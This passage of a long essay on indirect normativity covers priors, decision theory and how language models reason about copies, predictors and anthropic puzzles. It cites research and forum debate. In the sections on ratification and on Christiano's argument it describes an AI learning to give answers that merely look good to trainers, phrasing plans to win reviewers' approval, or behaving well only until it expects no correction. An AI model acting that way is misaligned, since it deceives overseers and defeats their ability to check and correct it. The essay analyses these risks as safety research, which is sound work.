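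This fits the problem of the panels well. The AI should discount a panel for being deceived, but not for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Teaching it the difference is hard. The essay lists dozens of features that can make reasoning more trustworthy, such as valid logic, credible priors and a fair hearing for objections, and assumes that no simple theory will cover them all. It also warns against having the AI search for whatever people would endorse most, since the top result would probably exploit some flaw in their judgement.

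The AI would therefore have to keep learning from and with people what is legitimate, and the scheme's safety depends on whether early mistakes shrink. For example, an error that shrinks by 20% with each round of revision falls to about 11% of its original size after ten rounds, while one that grows by 10% each round reaches about 2.6 times its original size. The essay expresses hope for an argument that an approximately legitimate AI would become more so, but doesn't yet offer one. It also acknowledges that an AI that recognized many kinds of manipulation but missed a few could still cause a catastrophe. One commenter doubted that there is a single standard of legitimacy for the AI to approach, because people's ideas of good reasoning conflict, and slightly different starting points might lead to results that each side would find unacceptable.

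### Letting people refuse

Ratification, the last heading on Bostrom's list of design choices, is a check that doesn't depend on the AI being right about philosophy. If people review a plan before the AI carries it out, they can reject it even if it follows from the AI's prior and decision theory. For example, if the AI plans to drain a treasured wetland to benefit worlds that don't exist, a reviewer can say no without having a better theory.

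Reviewers catch fewer bad plans when the faults are hard to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI proposes 100 bad plans. Ordinary judgement can show what is wrong with 80 of them, but the faults in the other 20 depend on disputed questions about priors or decision theory. If reviewers catch 90% of the 80 and 10% of the 20, they stop 72 + 2 = 74 plans. Of the 26 that get through, 18 depend on the disputed questions, so their share rises from a fifth to more than two thirds.

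The reviewers also have to rely on the AI's account of what would happen. Matolcsi's Oracle would have honestly told them that the President would approve of surrender. An AI that scores actions by people's approval may learn to describe its plans in whatever way gets them approved, unless it gives no weight to approval obtained that way.

Designers could reduce these problems by requiring reviewers to ratify changes to the AI's reasoning as well as its plans. Before the AI replaced its decision theory or stopped counting certain panels, it would have to show what it would do differently in cases people understand, such as the hitchhiker or the copy. The reviewers might not know which theory was right, but they could keep the AI from making the change permanent while they were still debating it.

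## Reasoning learned from human data

Reviewers who wanted to ratify a change in a current AI's decision theory would first have to find out what its decision theory was. The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, don't write a prior or a decision theory into them. They train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. They then train it further by rewarding answers that people like or that a program can confirm, such as the solution to an equation. The trained network has some way of handling evidence, copies of itself and people who predict it, but nobody chose that way from a list of theories.

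### What takes the place of a prior

Training data don't fully determine what a network will do, because many settings of its parameters fit the same text. The network's design and training procedure make some of these settings more likely than others, a tendency called *inductive bias*. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an explanation of Christiano's work on the subject, one can think of this bias as the network's prior, because it affects what the network expects in cases unlike its training data.

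Learning from human text removes some of the earlier worries. A language model is trained on nature poetry, conservation law and many arguments about whether ecosystems matter, so it is unlikely to start with odds of 1,024 to 1 that people don't care about a wetland just because one program is ten bits shorter than another. Nothing forces it to multiply every promised payoff by a probability, so a stranger who promises a googolplex lives has no formula to exploit. The text also includes arguments for each decision theory and many accounts of people who changed how they reason, so it is less important for designers to choose the right theory in advance.

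The ten-bit problem remains, though. If models A and B fit all the text equally well, the network's inductive bias will favour one of them, and more text of the same kind won't correct that bias. With the universal prior, designers could at least specify the machine and compare the lengths of two programs, but nobody can yet calculate which account of humanity a network's design favours. Human text also doesn't settle which decision theory to use, since people have defended both answers to Newcomb's problem for decades.

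### Why Christiano thought networks have the wrong prior

In 2020 Christiano argued that training a neural network in the ordinary way uses the wrong prior, and that this is a safety problem. If people train a network to answer questions, some of which they can't check, it could learn to give either accurate answers or whatever answers would look best to its trainers. The two policies give the same answers to questions the trainers can check carefully, so the training data don't distinguish them. Christiano thought the policy of looking good might be much simpler, because it involves only things people can verify. A network biased towards simplicity would then learn that policy.

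An AI that extrapolates values would face this kind of question. If people ask what they would conclude about the wetland after ten thousand years, an accurate network might give a 23% chance that they would treasure it. A network that optimizes for looking good would give whatever figure its trainers found plausible. The trainers could not mark either answer wrong.

Christiano also worried that information people can't check may be very useful for gaining influence. An AI that uses it to pursue its own long-term goals could outcompete AIs trained to help humanity by pursuing goals people can check.

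His other argument resembles the one about lying agents in the universal prior, except that the agent is the network itself. Many possible goals would give a network a reason to predict well during training, because people would change it if it didn't. Some of these goals may be simple to describe. A network with such a goal might be able to answer questions people can't check, and do so for some time, but stop once it expected that nobody would correct it.

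Both arguments rely on an informal idea of which policies are simple for a network, and it isn't clear that looking good is simpler than being accurate. A policy of looking good requires a model of the trainers, as well as a good model of the world to satisfy them on everything they can check. The arguments show why high accuracy on checkable questions is weak evidence of accuracy on other questions, but they don't show how often a network would learn to look good rather than be accurate.

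### Learning the prior from people

Christiano proposed to remedy this by having people supply the prior. His scheme, *learning the prior*, starts with a set of questions D whose answers people know and a very different set D* whose answers they don't.

1. Search for a set of background notes, Z, that people can understand. The notes might contain trends, rules of thumb and guesses about important quantities.
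2. Ask people how plausible the notes are in themselves. This gives P(Z).
3. Ask people to answer the questions in D on the assumption that the notes are true, and see how much probability they give to the known answers.
4. Keep the notes with the highest total score, log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over every question x in D and its known answer y.
5. Give these notes to people and ask them to answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
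6. Train a network to imitate those people, and use it to answer the rest of D*.

People couldn't do steps 2 and 3 for every possible set of notes, so networks would learn to imitate their judgements in those steps too. The networks still have to generalize, but only from a random sample of human judgements to others of the same kind. The scheme relies on people's expectations about the world when it moves from familiar questions to unfamiliar ones.

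In the earlier example of groups deliberating about the wetland, D would contain the verdicts reached after up to 100 days of deliberation, and D* would contain the question of what the verdict would be after ten thousand years. Notes in which opinions settle (a 14% chance of treasuring the wetland) fit D as well as notes in which the trend continues (23%). The result therefore depends on which notes people find more plausible, instead of which has the shorter program.

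Suppose people give 60% weight to the notes under which opinions settle and 40% to the other set. Step 4 keeps only the first set, so the AI acts on a 14% chance and drains the wetland. If it had kept both sets and weighted them, the chance would have been 17.6%, just above the one-in-six threshold for keeping the wetland. Christiano said he wanted to represent the full range of hypotheses, but *Notes on Learning the Prior* argues that the versions described concretely so far seem to select a single best set of notes.

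The scheme's main difficulty is the size of the notes, Z. A few pages would limit the AI to what people can work out from a few pages. To do better, the AI might need notes as long as an encyclopedia, or a library too large for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that another network could represent the library and explain it in small pieces, or that AIs could debate what it implied. Either might be enough to answer one question, which may depend on only a small part of the library. Judging whether the whole library is plausible is harder, because a falsehood could be anywhere in it.

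About a year later Christiano wrote that he had generally moved away from having another network represent the notes. He now thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary, unaligned network that the scheme was meant to replace. In April 2022 Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, went further, saying he thought Z would probably end up being a network's own weights (its adjustable numbers). Beth Barnes, who had also worked on the idea, said on a podcast that they had nothing in mind that seemed likely to work, although she thought it was the right sort of direction.

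Barnes compared Christiano's scheme to *microscope AI*, in which people train a network normally and then use interpretability tools to extract what it knows in a form they can understand. Christiano's scheme would search for that form directly. If Irving is right, the two may be much the same project. Either would let people see why an AI expected them to treasure the wetland, but only if they could translate most of what a network knows.

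### Skill at decision theory and opinions about it

Without a way to read a network's reasoning, researchers can ask it questions. In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors introduced a dataset, now called DTBench, about problems like Newcomb's. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes its two parts:

- 407 questions test skill and have objectively correct answers. A model might have to work out what a causal reasoner would do in an unfamiliar case. Random guessing scores 40%, so a score of 70% is only halfway from guessing to perfect.
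- 130 questions ask for attitudes, such as whether to take one box or two. Experts disagree about these, so Epoch AI does not score them.

A model could get all 407 right and still hold any view on the 130, as human decision theorists do. In practice, capability and attitude seem to be related. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably. The paper credits Oesterheld and colleagues with finding the trend first.

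One explanation is that better reasoners see the weakness of causal decision theory. Another is that more capable models have absorbed more online writing about decision theory, where defenders of one-boxing are unusually active. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Most academic decision theorists who take both boxes would not accept a model's agreement with LessWrong as a sign of good reasoning.

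After Anthropic published its results, Emery Cooper, who works on decision theory, looked at the 33 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer and found that 16 of them partly measured something else. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal reasoner than an evidential one, and the model has to say whether the assistant *must* warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The scoring counts this as a causal answer, although a convinced evidentialist could also think the assistant has no such duty.

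In 13 of the other 17, Cooper thought evidential and logical theories would recommend the same answer, so the model's answer went against both. One of those 13 resembled the problem of the cat and the parasite. Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of leaving the cat alone, which both theories reject if the reasoner knows its own inclinations well enough. This choice looks more like a mistake than a considered preference for a rival theory.

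A score for "evidential" attitudes therefore mostly measures how often a model rejects causal decision theory, and is little evidence of which theory it would use instead. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory, a logical theory, 100 times out of 100 when asked openly which theory is correct. The distinction could matter a great deal because an updateless AI may give up real wetlands for the sake of worlds it knows don't exist, while an evidential AI that updates on what it sees won't.

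### How training can change a model's decision theory

That research note mainly describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. They gave the model 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma to play against a copy of itself. In one version, the model and its copy each run a market stall selling the same goods, and each must either hold its price or slash it. Each gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

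Kimi made 16 attempts at each version in every training step. Each attempt got the average score it would earn against the other 15, and training reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose 12 attempts hold and 4 slash:

- An attempt that holds meets 11 others that hold and 4 that slash, so it scores (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15, or about 0.47.
- An attempt that slashes meets 12 that hold and 3 that slash, so it scores (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6.
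- The group's average is 0.75.

Training therefore makes slashing more likely than before, and holding less likely, until every attempt slashes and scores 0, although every attempt would have scored 1 if all had held. The procedure compares attempts while treating the rest of the group as fixed, which is how a causal reasoner compares actions. Training can thus favour causal decision theory without anyone writing it into the model.

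The change also affected what Kimi said in abstract discussion. Over 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely after 70 steps to say that causal decision theory is correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from purely evidential to purely causal and only 2 moved the other way. The net change was about 32% of the answers that had been purely evidential.

Wording still made a large difference. Before training, Kimi never agreed that it was irrational to cooperate with a copy, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the experimenters asked whether *LessWrong* recommended irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Its reasoning in those cases seemed to lead it back to favouring cooperation.

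The experimenters made the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a product on dilemmas like these. Training in which many AIs work together or compete may shift opinions in the same direction, but probably more weakly and with more noise, and deliberate training for some other attitude might easily cancel the shift. Still, the experiment shows that feedback given for one purpose can change a model's opinions about decision theory, so a developer could unknowingly train away opinions that idealized people would have endorsed.

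### Playing against a similar model

A model's opinion about Newcomb's problem need not match what it does in a game. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They took ten samples for each decision. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they did, the models behaved very differently:

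| Model | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | switches abruptly to full cooperation |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | moves to full cooperation over several levels |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | also goes from full defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, and never above that |
| GPT-5.4 mini | always defects |
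| GPT-4o | mixes both actions throughout, cooperating slightly more |

The six models in the first three rows reach full cooperation at between 60% and 80% similarity. Their written reasoning suggests that they cooperate for selfish reasons. Arguments about the player's own payoff were common in every condition, and the argument that similar players will choose alike appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning at high similarity. Concern for the two players' total welfare was mostly absent.

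Several models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, so they also had to assume what it would do otherwise. In the earlier dilemma between two programs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. At 60% similarity, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If a dissimilar player always defects, defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate. But if a dissimilar player always does the opposite of what the model does, defecting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, so the model should defect. Models usually made the first assumption, but in a few cases they made the second.

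Kundu and colleagues also tried to write down the rule that many of the models seemed to follow. An agent considers switching from its present strategy to another, and assumes that each other agent will make the same switch with probability b. If b is 0, this is ordinary game theory, in which everyone else's choice stays fixed. If b is 1, the agents choose whatever is best for all of them to do together. For values in between, with n players, they prove that a stable outcome can be worse for a player than the best common strategy by at most

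R × (1 − b^(n−1))

where R is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs. At 95% similarity, two players can lose at most 5% of R, but for eleven players the limit is about 40%. In the experiments, too, cooperation became very difficult with more than two players.

These choices were easy to change. Some models cooperated much less when the experimenters described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise, so anybody could get one of these two to cooperate by making up a number. An AI that bargains for humanity with distant agents would need to be harder to fool.

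GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told that the other player was 100% similar, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same company, always named functional decision theory as correct. It would be unwise to infer from Sol's stated view that it would cooperate, although these are different models and neither has contradicted itself. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews research on the gap between the values models state and the ones they act on. Gu and colleagues found substantial differences between the preferences models stated and the ones their choices revealed, and Rozen and colleagues found that models' apparent consistency depended strongly on how they were asked.

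### Sleeping Beauty and other inherited answers

The evidence on anthropic reasoning is much thinner. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal exploration in which major models all gave the same three answers. They took one box in Newcomb's problem. They chose to smoke in the smoking lesion, where a hidden condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes (the same structure as the cat problem). In Sleeping Beauty they gave heads a probability of 1/3, as the self-indication assumption (SIA) does, and they tended to be most confident in this answer.

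The post suggests that these answers may be more common in the models' training text, or easier to reach by reasoning in words. It says thousands of trials per model would have been preferable, so the unanimity is only a reason to run a proper test.

Such a test would have to look at how the answers fit together. A model could take one box for evidential reasons and also give tails a probability of 2/3 when it plays Beauty. Suppose it can buy Armstrong's coupons, which pay £1 after tails, for £x each. As an evidential reasoner, it expects to buy twice after tails, so it calculates

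2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − 5x/3

and will pay up to 80p. But buying above 67p loses money over the whole experiment, so at 75p Beauty loses an average of 12.5p each time she goes through it. This is the double counting that Armstrong's pairing of rules avoids. People can hold both opinions for years and never place the bet. An AI that learned them separately from human text might act on both at once in a world with a trillion copies of itself. A logical reasoner would stop at 67p even if it gave the same answer of 1/3 for heads, so the models' stated answers don't reveal which kind of reasoner they are.

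### Whether philosophical skill will keep up

Optimists can point out that human text contains much good sense as well as these puzzles. The man who told Kosoy that no argument about other universes would persuade him to stab his family had no theory of simulations to explain why. A model trained on the writing of people like him may have acquired the same reluctance. Language models also help professional philosophers. Wiblin's interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, recorded in February 2026, covers "how absurdly useful ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy". However, MacAskill can judge the model's answers, and an AI that extrapolates values would often have no one to do this.

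*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, gives a more general reason for optimism. Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks philosophy is a science in the way that mathematics is. In his view, it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, and it advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers rather than the visions of a few geniuses. If so, an AI that can do research in the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too, and many copies could work on small parts of a problem at once.

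The post nevertheless concludes, without much confidence, that Wei Dai is more likely to be right. Dai has argued that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to use different methods. It would be suspicious if the same techniques for building AI happened to work equally well for both. A commenter added that science and mathematics have at least imperfect formalizations, in the universal prior and in logic, while philosophy has nothing like them. Another thought philosophy was distinctive in how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, since contradictions are harder to spot than in mathematics and experiments rarely help.

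In a 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, Dai discussed whether the wisdom (philosophical and strategic competence) of the most advanced AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Training on feedback gives some reason to expect a lag. A program can check thousands of proofs or pieces of code in an hour, and each result improves the model, but nobody can grade essays on anthropic reasoning that way. If developers reward the essays that human readers find convincing, they may get models better at convincing readers, as in Christiano's argument about answers that look good.

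Readers may also reject good philosophy because it sounds strange. Another Forethought episode discusses how selecting against moral conclusions that people find weird could lock in something mediocre. Many moral views that are now ordinary, such as that slavery is wrong, once seemed odd to most people. But the conclusion that we should drain a treasured wetland to benefit worlds that don't exist is also weird, and people would be right to distrust a model that reached it. Trainers who can't tell these cases apart will accept some bad arguments or reject some good ones.

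Williamson's view suggests testing whether specialists judge AI contributions to philosophy to be keeping pace with AI contributions to science. This comparison would be fairly informative now, but less so if developers began to train models on specialists' approval, because the models could then win that approval without doing better philosophy.

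## Is the machinery less fragile than values?

Developers who can't make an AI a good philosopher about everything will want to know which of its mistakes would be tolerable. A common answer is that its reasoning machinery only has to be roughly right, while its values have to be almost exactly right. If so, indirect normativity looks attractive, because it replaces a fragile list of values with a process that depends on the less fragile reasoning machinery.

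### What counts as fragile

*Fragility* is how much is lost from a small error. It differs from how likely the error is, and from whether anything would correct it. A designer needs all three:

expected loss = P(error) × P(nothing corrects it) × loss if it stays

Suppose one fault has a 50% chance of occurring and evidence would correct it 99% of the time. Another has a 1% chance of occurring and nothing would correct it. Either would cost 100 if it stayed. The two are equally fragile, but the expected loss is 0.5 from the common fault and 1 from the rare one. (The formula leaves out damage that happens before the correction, which may be most of the damage.)

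Whether an error counts as small depends on how one measures it. In the wetland example, draining is worth 10 − 60p, where p is the chance that people would treasure the place. If the AI's estimate of p is off by two percentage points, it can lose at most 60 × 0.02 = 1.2, because it only makes the wrong choice when the two options are nearly equal in value. Values are no more fragile by this measure. If the AI's score for every option is within 1 of the truth, the option it picks is at most 2 worse than the best one.

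A list of values that omits a single item can be wrong by a huge amount about certain outcomes, and a powerful AI that searches for the highest score is likely to find exactly those outcomes. Yudkowsky's solar system full of smiley faces is an example. Small errors in the machinery can also have large effects. A difference of ten bits in program length changed the value of draining the wetland from 9.9 to −49.9. Causal and logical decision theory agree about nearly all everyday choices, but an AI that deals with its own copies all day will often face choices on which they disagree.

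### Why the machinery may be sturdier

Failed predictions show when an AI's way of forming beliefs is broken, and people or training procedures can use them to improve it. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argued that one simple kind of repair also improves the AI's beliefs about everything else, but that nothing comparable pulls an AI towards the right utility function. He argued that there are endless possible utility functions, and that many are stable, in that an AI that had one would choose to keep it.

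A critic of this argument objected that training changes a network's behaviour directly and its beliefs only indirectly, and that few of the many behaviours that score well in training are good. The critic thought this left only the claim that an AI gets more data about whether its predictions are right than about whether its goals are. How much this difference matters, in the critic's view, depends on the network's prior. The objection seems right about questions that training never checks. It weakens Yudkowsky's point about ordinary beliefs less, since an AI that is wrong about how bridges carry weight will soon get evidence of its mistake when a bridge collapses.

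Selection also favors good machinery. An AI that reasons badly about people, machines and money will probably never be powerful enough to decide what happens to the world, but an AI with terrible values might be. So among AIs that powerful, bad reasoning should be rarer than bad values. This applies only to the reasoning an AI needs to be powerful. It doesn't apply to the choice between the two rules for counting observers, because an AI could run every factory on Earth with either rule.

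A participant in a 2015 reading group on Bostrom's book went further and questioned whether good epistemology matters so much for acting well. Plenty of animals thrive with very poor models of the world, and some people have behaved admirably because of false beliefs. This is a fair point about people, who have their values before they do any epistemology, but it is weaker for an AI that has to find its values by reasoning about people.

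Christiano was content to leave decision theory to an AI that reasoned about as well as a person, and he took a similar view of self-modification. He thought such an AI would treat rewriting itself as one more decision under logical uncertainty, even though it can't formally trust its own reasoning. People change their habits without proof that their minds are reliable, but they do so slowly and can usually change them back.

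Bostrom thought that close enough may do, partly because the universe has resources to spare. Another member of the reading group pointed out that this depends on what people value. Even if each person can use only so much, the rest could support more people, and on some views every extra happy life is as valuable as the last. The AI that bargains badly keeps one cent of every $10, or a thousandth. If the first thousandth of the universe's resources provides nearly everything worth having, that AI loses very little, but a total utilitarian would say it loses 99.9% of the future's value. How fragile the decision theory is therefore depends on the values the AI is meant to extrapolate.

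### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

The argument that the machinery is fragile came up in a forum discussion about the history of the field. Someone asked why the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had treated decision theory as a problem to solve before anyone built a powerful AI. The questioner would have expected a self-improving AI to replace its flawed parts, including its decision theory.

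Rob Bensinger, who worked at the institute, had said that it studied decision theory to clear up a confusion. He took the strange advice that causal and evidential theories give as a sign that people misunderstood something basic about decisions, and he thought that fixing this should help them understand how powerful optimizers work. He said the worry was never that somebody would believe in causal decision theory and build it into an AI. He didn't mind if an AI came to reason well by accident, as long as it did reason well and was safe. If that was the motive, the institute's priorities are not much evidence that a small error in decision theory would be disastrous.

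Yudkowsky had also given a reason that does concern fragility. In 2018 he remarked that decision theory has several fixed points, or reflectively stable rules, and that an agent that starts with causal decision theory arrives at Son-of-CDT instead of a logical decision theory. He said that, as with utility functions, designers want some things from decision theory that an AI won't necessarily produce by becoming more competent. Although he contrasted prediction with values, he treated decision theory as similar to values in this respect.

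One participant in the forum discussion agreed. They thought decision theory was probably more like values than like beliefs about the world, because there is no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to end up with the same one. Causal and evidential agents, for example, would turn themselves into different kinds of agent. The participant thought the choice of universal prior was the main other thing that might be subjective in the same way.

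Another person found this extremely unlikely and asked whether greater intelligence would reliably lead an agent to cooperate with its copies. Someone replied that a causal agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with a twin, but would still not become the same kind of agent that an evidential agent would become. Jesse Clifton, a researcher who has worked on updateless decision theory, pointed out the usual limit on the rewritten causal agent, known as Son-of-CDT, which is that it cooperates only with twins that its creation physically affects.

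The sceptic then conceded that decision theories may not all converge, but replied that priors don't either, since they converge only within classes that allow the same possibilities. The sceptic guessed that decision theories also fall into classes, and that all minds anyone builds will belong to one of them, but was not confident of this and said it had not been studied.

Theorems support this picture for priors, and *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) proposes making it part of the standard for a good prior. Subjective Bayesians ask only that a reasoner's starting probabilities be coherent, and objective Bayesians also want them to be as even as possible. The paper defends "convergentist" Bayesianism, which also considers where the prior leads, in particular whether the reasoner's later beliefs would converge to the truth. Designers could use such a standard without agreeing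 on one correct prior. However, many priors would meet it, and reasoners who start from different ones may disagree for a long time before they converge.

Convergence to the truth also happens only under certain conditions. *Deceptive Credences* (Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, 2020) examines several ways in which it fails. In the most extreme, a reasoner becomes ever more certain of a false hypothesis as the evidence comes in. That would be worse than a prior that doesn't change, because the reasoner's growing confidence looks like learning.

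Decision theory has no comparable theorem about classes. Even causal agents may not all belong to the same class. Two causal AIs with the same goal can build successors that choose differently in Newcomb's problem, just because one could rewrite itself before Omega's scan and the other only afterwards, and both successors would keep their decision procedures.

Philosophers mostly ask which choice is rational, but an AI developer asks which algorithm it would be rational to build. A participant in another discussion pointed out that the rival decision theories mostly imply the same answer to the developer's question. Even a causal decision theorist will not usually want to build an AI that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the design comes before the prediction and affects it. The choice of starting rule is therefore less risky than the philosophical disputes make it seem, at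 least for predictions that nobody has made yet.

On the evidence so far, the participant who compared decision theory to values has the stronger case about whether an AI would correct itself, and the sceptic has the stronger one about priors, but neither showed how much would be lost.

### Comparing the components

The last row of this table gives a fixed list of values, for comparison.

| | Does evidence correct an error? | Would the AI correct it on reflection? | How large is the loss if it stays? |
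|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Often, because hypotheses that predict badly lose weight. Not when the rivals predict the same data. | Partly. It may notice that its choice of machine was arbitrary, but it judges the alternatives by the prior it has. | Anything from nothing, if data settle the question, to everything, if simulators supply the values. |
| Anthropic rule | Rarely, because copies with the same evidence also remember the same failures. | Unclear. It could choose a policy without counting observers, but must first know how much copies matter. | Small if only the original can do much. Very large if the rule changes whose values the AI serves. |
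| Logical estimates | Yes for calculations it can finish. No for a reflection too long to run. | Probably, because better estimates help with almost any goal. | Limited for one decision with ordinary stakes. Large if one mistake settles many verdicts. |
| Decision theory | No, because rival rules can agree about every observation and still recommend different actions. | Only in part. A causal AI changes how it responds to future predictions and not to past ones. | Mostly resources, if it bargains badly. Possibly the values themselves, if it manipulates the verdict. |
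| Fixed list of values | No, because no observation contradicts a goal. | No, because changing the list looks bad by the list's own standard. | Possibly nearly everything, because the AI looks for the outcomes the list is most wrong about. |

Logical estimates are the least fragile part of the machinery. An AI that aims to make paperclips and an AI that aims for what people want both benefit from estimating the results of long calculations well, so either would try to get better at it. Nobody can check the estimate that matters most here, but at least the AI has no reason to keep a bad method.

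Decision theory does about as badly as values in the first column and only a little better in the second. Rachel, who took both boxes, saw the $1,000 she expected, so she had nothing to revise. If decision theory is less fragile than values, it is mainly because of the last column. An AI that loses most of its bargains still spends what it keeps on things people want. That advantage disappears if the AI stays idle to obtain an easier goal, or drains a wetland for the sake of worlds that aren't real.

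The entries for the prior are the widest, and designers have more room to influence them. One commenter in a forum discussion suggested giving up the search for the one correct prior and adding a "pure learning" phase. An operator would override the AI's controls and force it to try all sorts of outputs, until even an AI that believed disobedience led to Hell had seen that disobeying was harmless. The commenter accepted that an absurd prior would take extremely long to correct, so designers would still need to start with one from a vaguely defined range of good priors.

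Another participant in the discussion asked about an AI whose prior favours a world exactly like ours, except that many good things happen if the Sun blows up. No period of forced exploration would correct that belief, because the only experiment that could refute it is blowing up the Sun, which nobody would allow. Forced exploration is therefore only useful for priors that are neither good already nor bad in this way, and nobody in the discussion could describe a set of priors that would reliably become good after enough of it.

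Even a "yes" in the first column assumes that the AI can recover from its first mistakes. Suppose an AI must choose one of two doors that lock behind it. In the first world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 every day forever and the right door leads to nothing. In the second world, the doors are swapped. If the AI picks the left door with probability r, it loses on average a share 1 − r of the possible reward in the first world and r in the second, so in at least one world it loses half or more. The AI will learn which world it is in from what it finds behind the door, but it can't use that information because the door has already locked.

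*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls an action like this a *trap*. Theorems about learning usually assume that there are no traps, or that no mistake made in a short period does too much harm. The real world has many traps, most obviously death, and there is no good general theory of what an agent should do when there may be traps. For an AI that extrapolates values, replacing the people it learns from would be another trap. So correcting the prior depends partly on the AI staying cautious while it learns, and that caution depends on its decision rule and its first guesses about values.

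### Can anyone separate the machinery from the values?

The table treats values as one more component, as research plans have often done. The 2014 agenda of Soares and Fallenstein puts decision theory and logical uncertainty in a chapter on reliable agent designs and value specification in another. The sceptic in the forum discussion doubted that there is a line between values and the other components. The sceptic argued that people's minds contain only a partial representation of what they value, and that turning it into a ranking of outcomes takes a lot of reasoning, which depends on how they handle evidence and choices. The sceptic wasn't sure how to talk about preferences at all without an epistemology and a decision theory.

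The mathematics of expected value supports this objection up to a point. An agent that maximizes Σ P(x) × U(x) responds only to the products, so one can change the probabilities and the utilities together without changing any choice. Compare two AIs that are considering draining the wetland:

- The first gives a 20% chance to people treasuring it, and scores the outcomes at −50 and 10. It expects 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 10 = −2.
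- The second gives a 10% chance, and scores the outcomes at −100 and about 8.9. It expects 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 8.9, which is also about −2.

Both AIs leave the wetland alone, and if the utilities for every other action were rescaled in the same way, the two AIs would agree about everything. One can describe the second AI as more confident that people wouldn't mind, or as caring more about the case in which they would.

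But the two AIs also make predictions that people can check. If people finish deliberating about a thousand such wetlands and end up treasuring about 200, the first AI was well calibrated and the second was not. So the difference between believing something and caring about it is real where observations can test the probabilities. For hypotheses that predict the same data, the difference may be little more than a choice of description. Evidence also never corrects the prior over those hypotheses, so the part of the prior that is hardest to distinguish from values shares their main weakness.

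Decision theory may be in the same position. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post, argues that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. People can still argue about it, as they do about many questions with no correct answer. If the post is right, causal decision theory is a rule that people may or may not want an AI to use, and an AI that uses it isn't mistaken in the way that an AI with a false belief about bridges is.

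The sceptic drew an optimistic conclusion from the lack of a clear line between reasoning and values. If reasoning has a lot of structure that leads different minds to converge, and values depend on reasoning, then values should converge somewhat too, and may be less arbitrary than they look. But disagreements about reasoning could carry over to values just as well. Two people with the same sympathies but different views about infinite payoffs may still want very different futures after reflecting for a thousand years.

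Clifton finds it plausible that how good the future would be, as he would judge it after reflection, is highly sensitive to the *combination* of values, decision theory and epistemology that a civilization ends up with. If so, he can't tell whether a small improvement in its philosophical competence would help or hurt. For example, the ten-bit prior does no harm in an AI that updates when it learns that people treasure the wetland. But if somebody replaces that AI's decision rule with an updateless one, perhaps with good arguments, the AI may drain the wetland anyway. This could happen even if the new rule is an improvement on its own and would be harmless with a better prior.

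Such cases make it risky to grade the components one at a time, as the table does, but the grades still have some use. A designer can ask whether a failed prediction would reveal a particular error, and that question has an answer even if nobody can say whether the error was in the AI's beliefs or its values.

### Idealizing part of the machinery

If some of the machinery depends partly on what people want, the idealized process should help determine it. Christiano's proposal to score actions instead of worlds leaves nearly all of the machinery to that process. A narrower version would leave only the parts that nothing else can correct. The AI would learn how bridges and brains work from data. It would use people's reflection to decide how much weight to give hypotheses that data can't distinguish, how much its copies matter, and whether to keep commitments to worlds that turned out not to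 exist.

This division protects against a risk in the broader version, that people might, on reflection, endorse a prior that assigns zero probability to a conclusion they dislike. If the AI adopted that prior, no later evidence could convince it of the conclusion. An AI that deferred to people only on questions that evidence can't settle would still discover their mistakes on other questions.

Someone in the discussion of learning phases had a similar hope. Even if there is no correct prior, there may be "the right prior for me", which one could work out and build into an AI. Someone replied that a formula for this prior would not be enough, because an AI with limited computing power can't work out everything the formula implies. It would start with an approximation of the prior and need a period of learning before anyone could rely on it.

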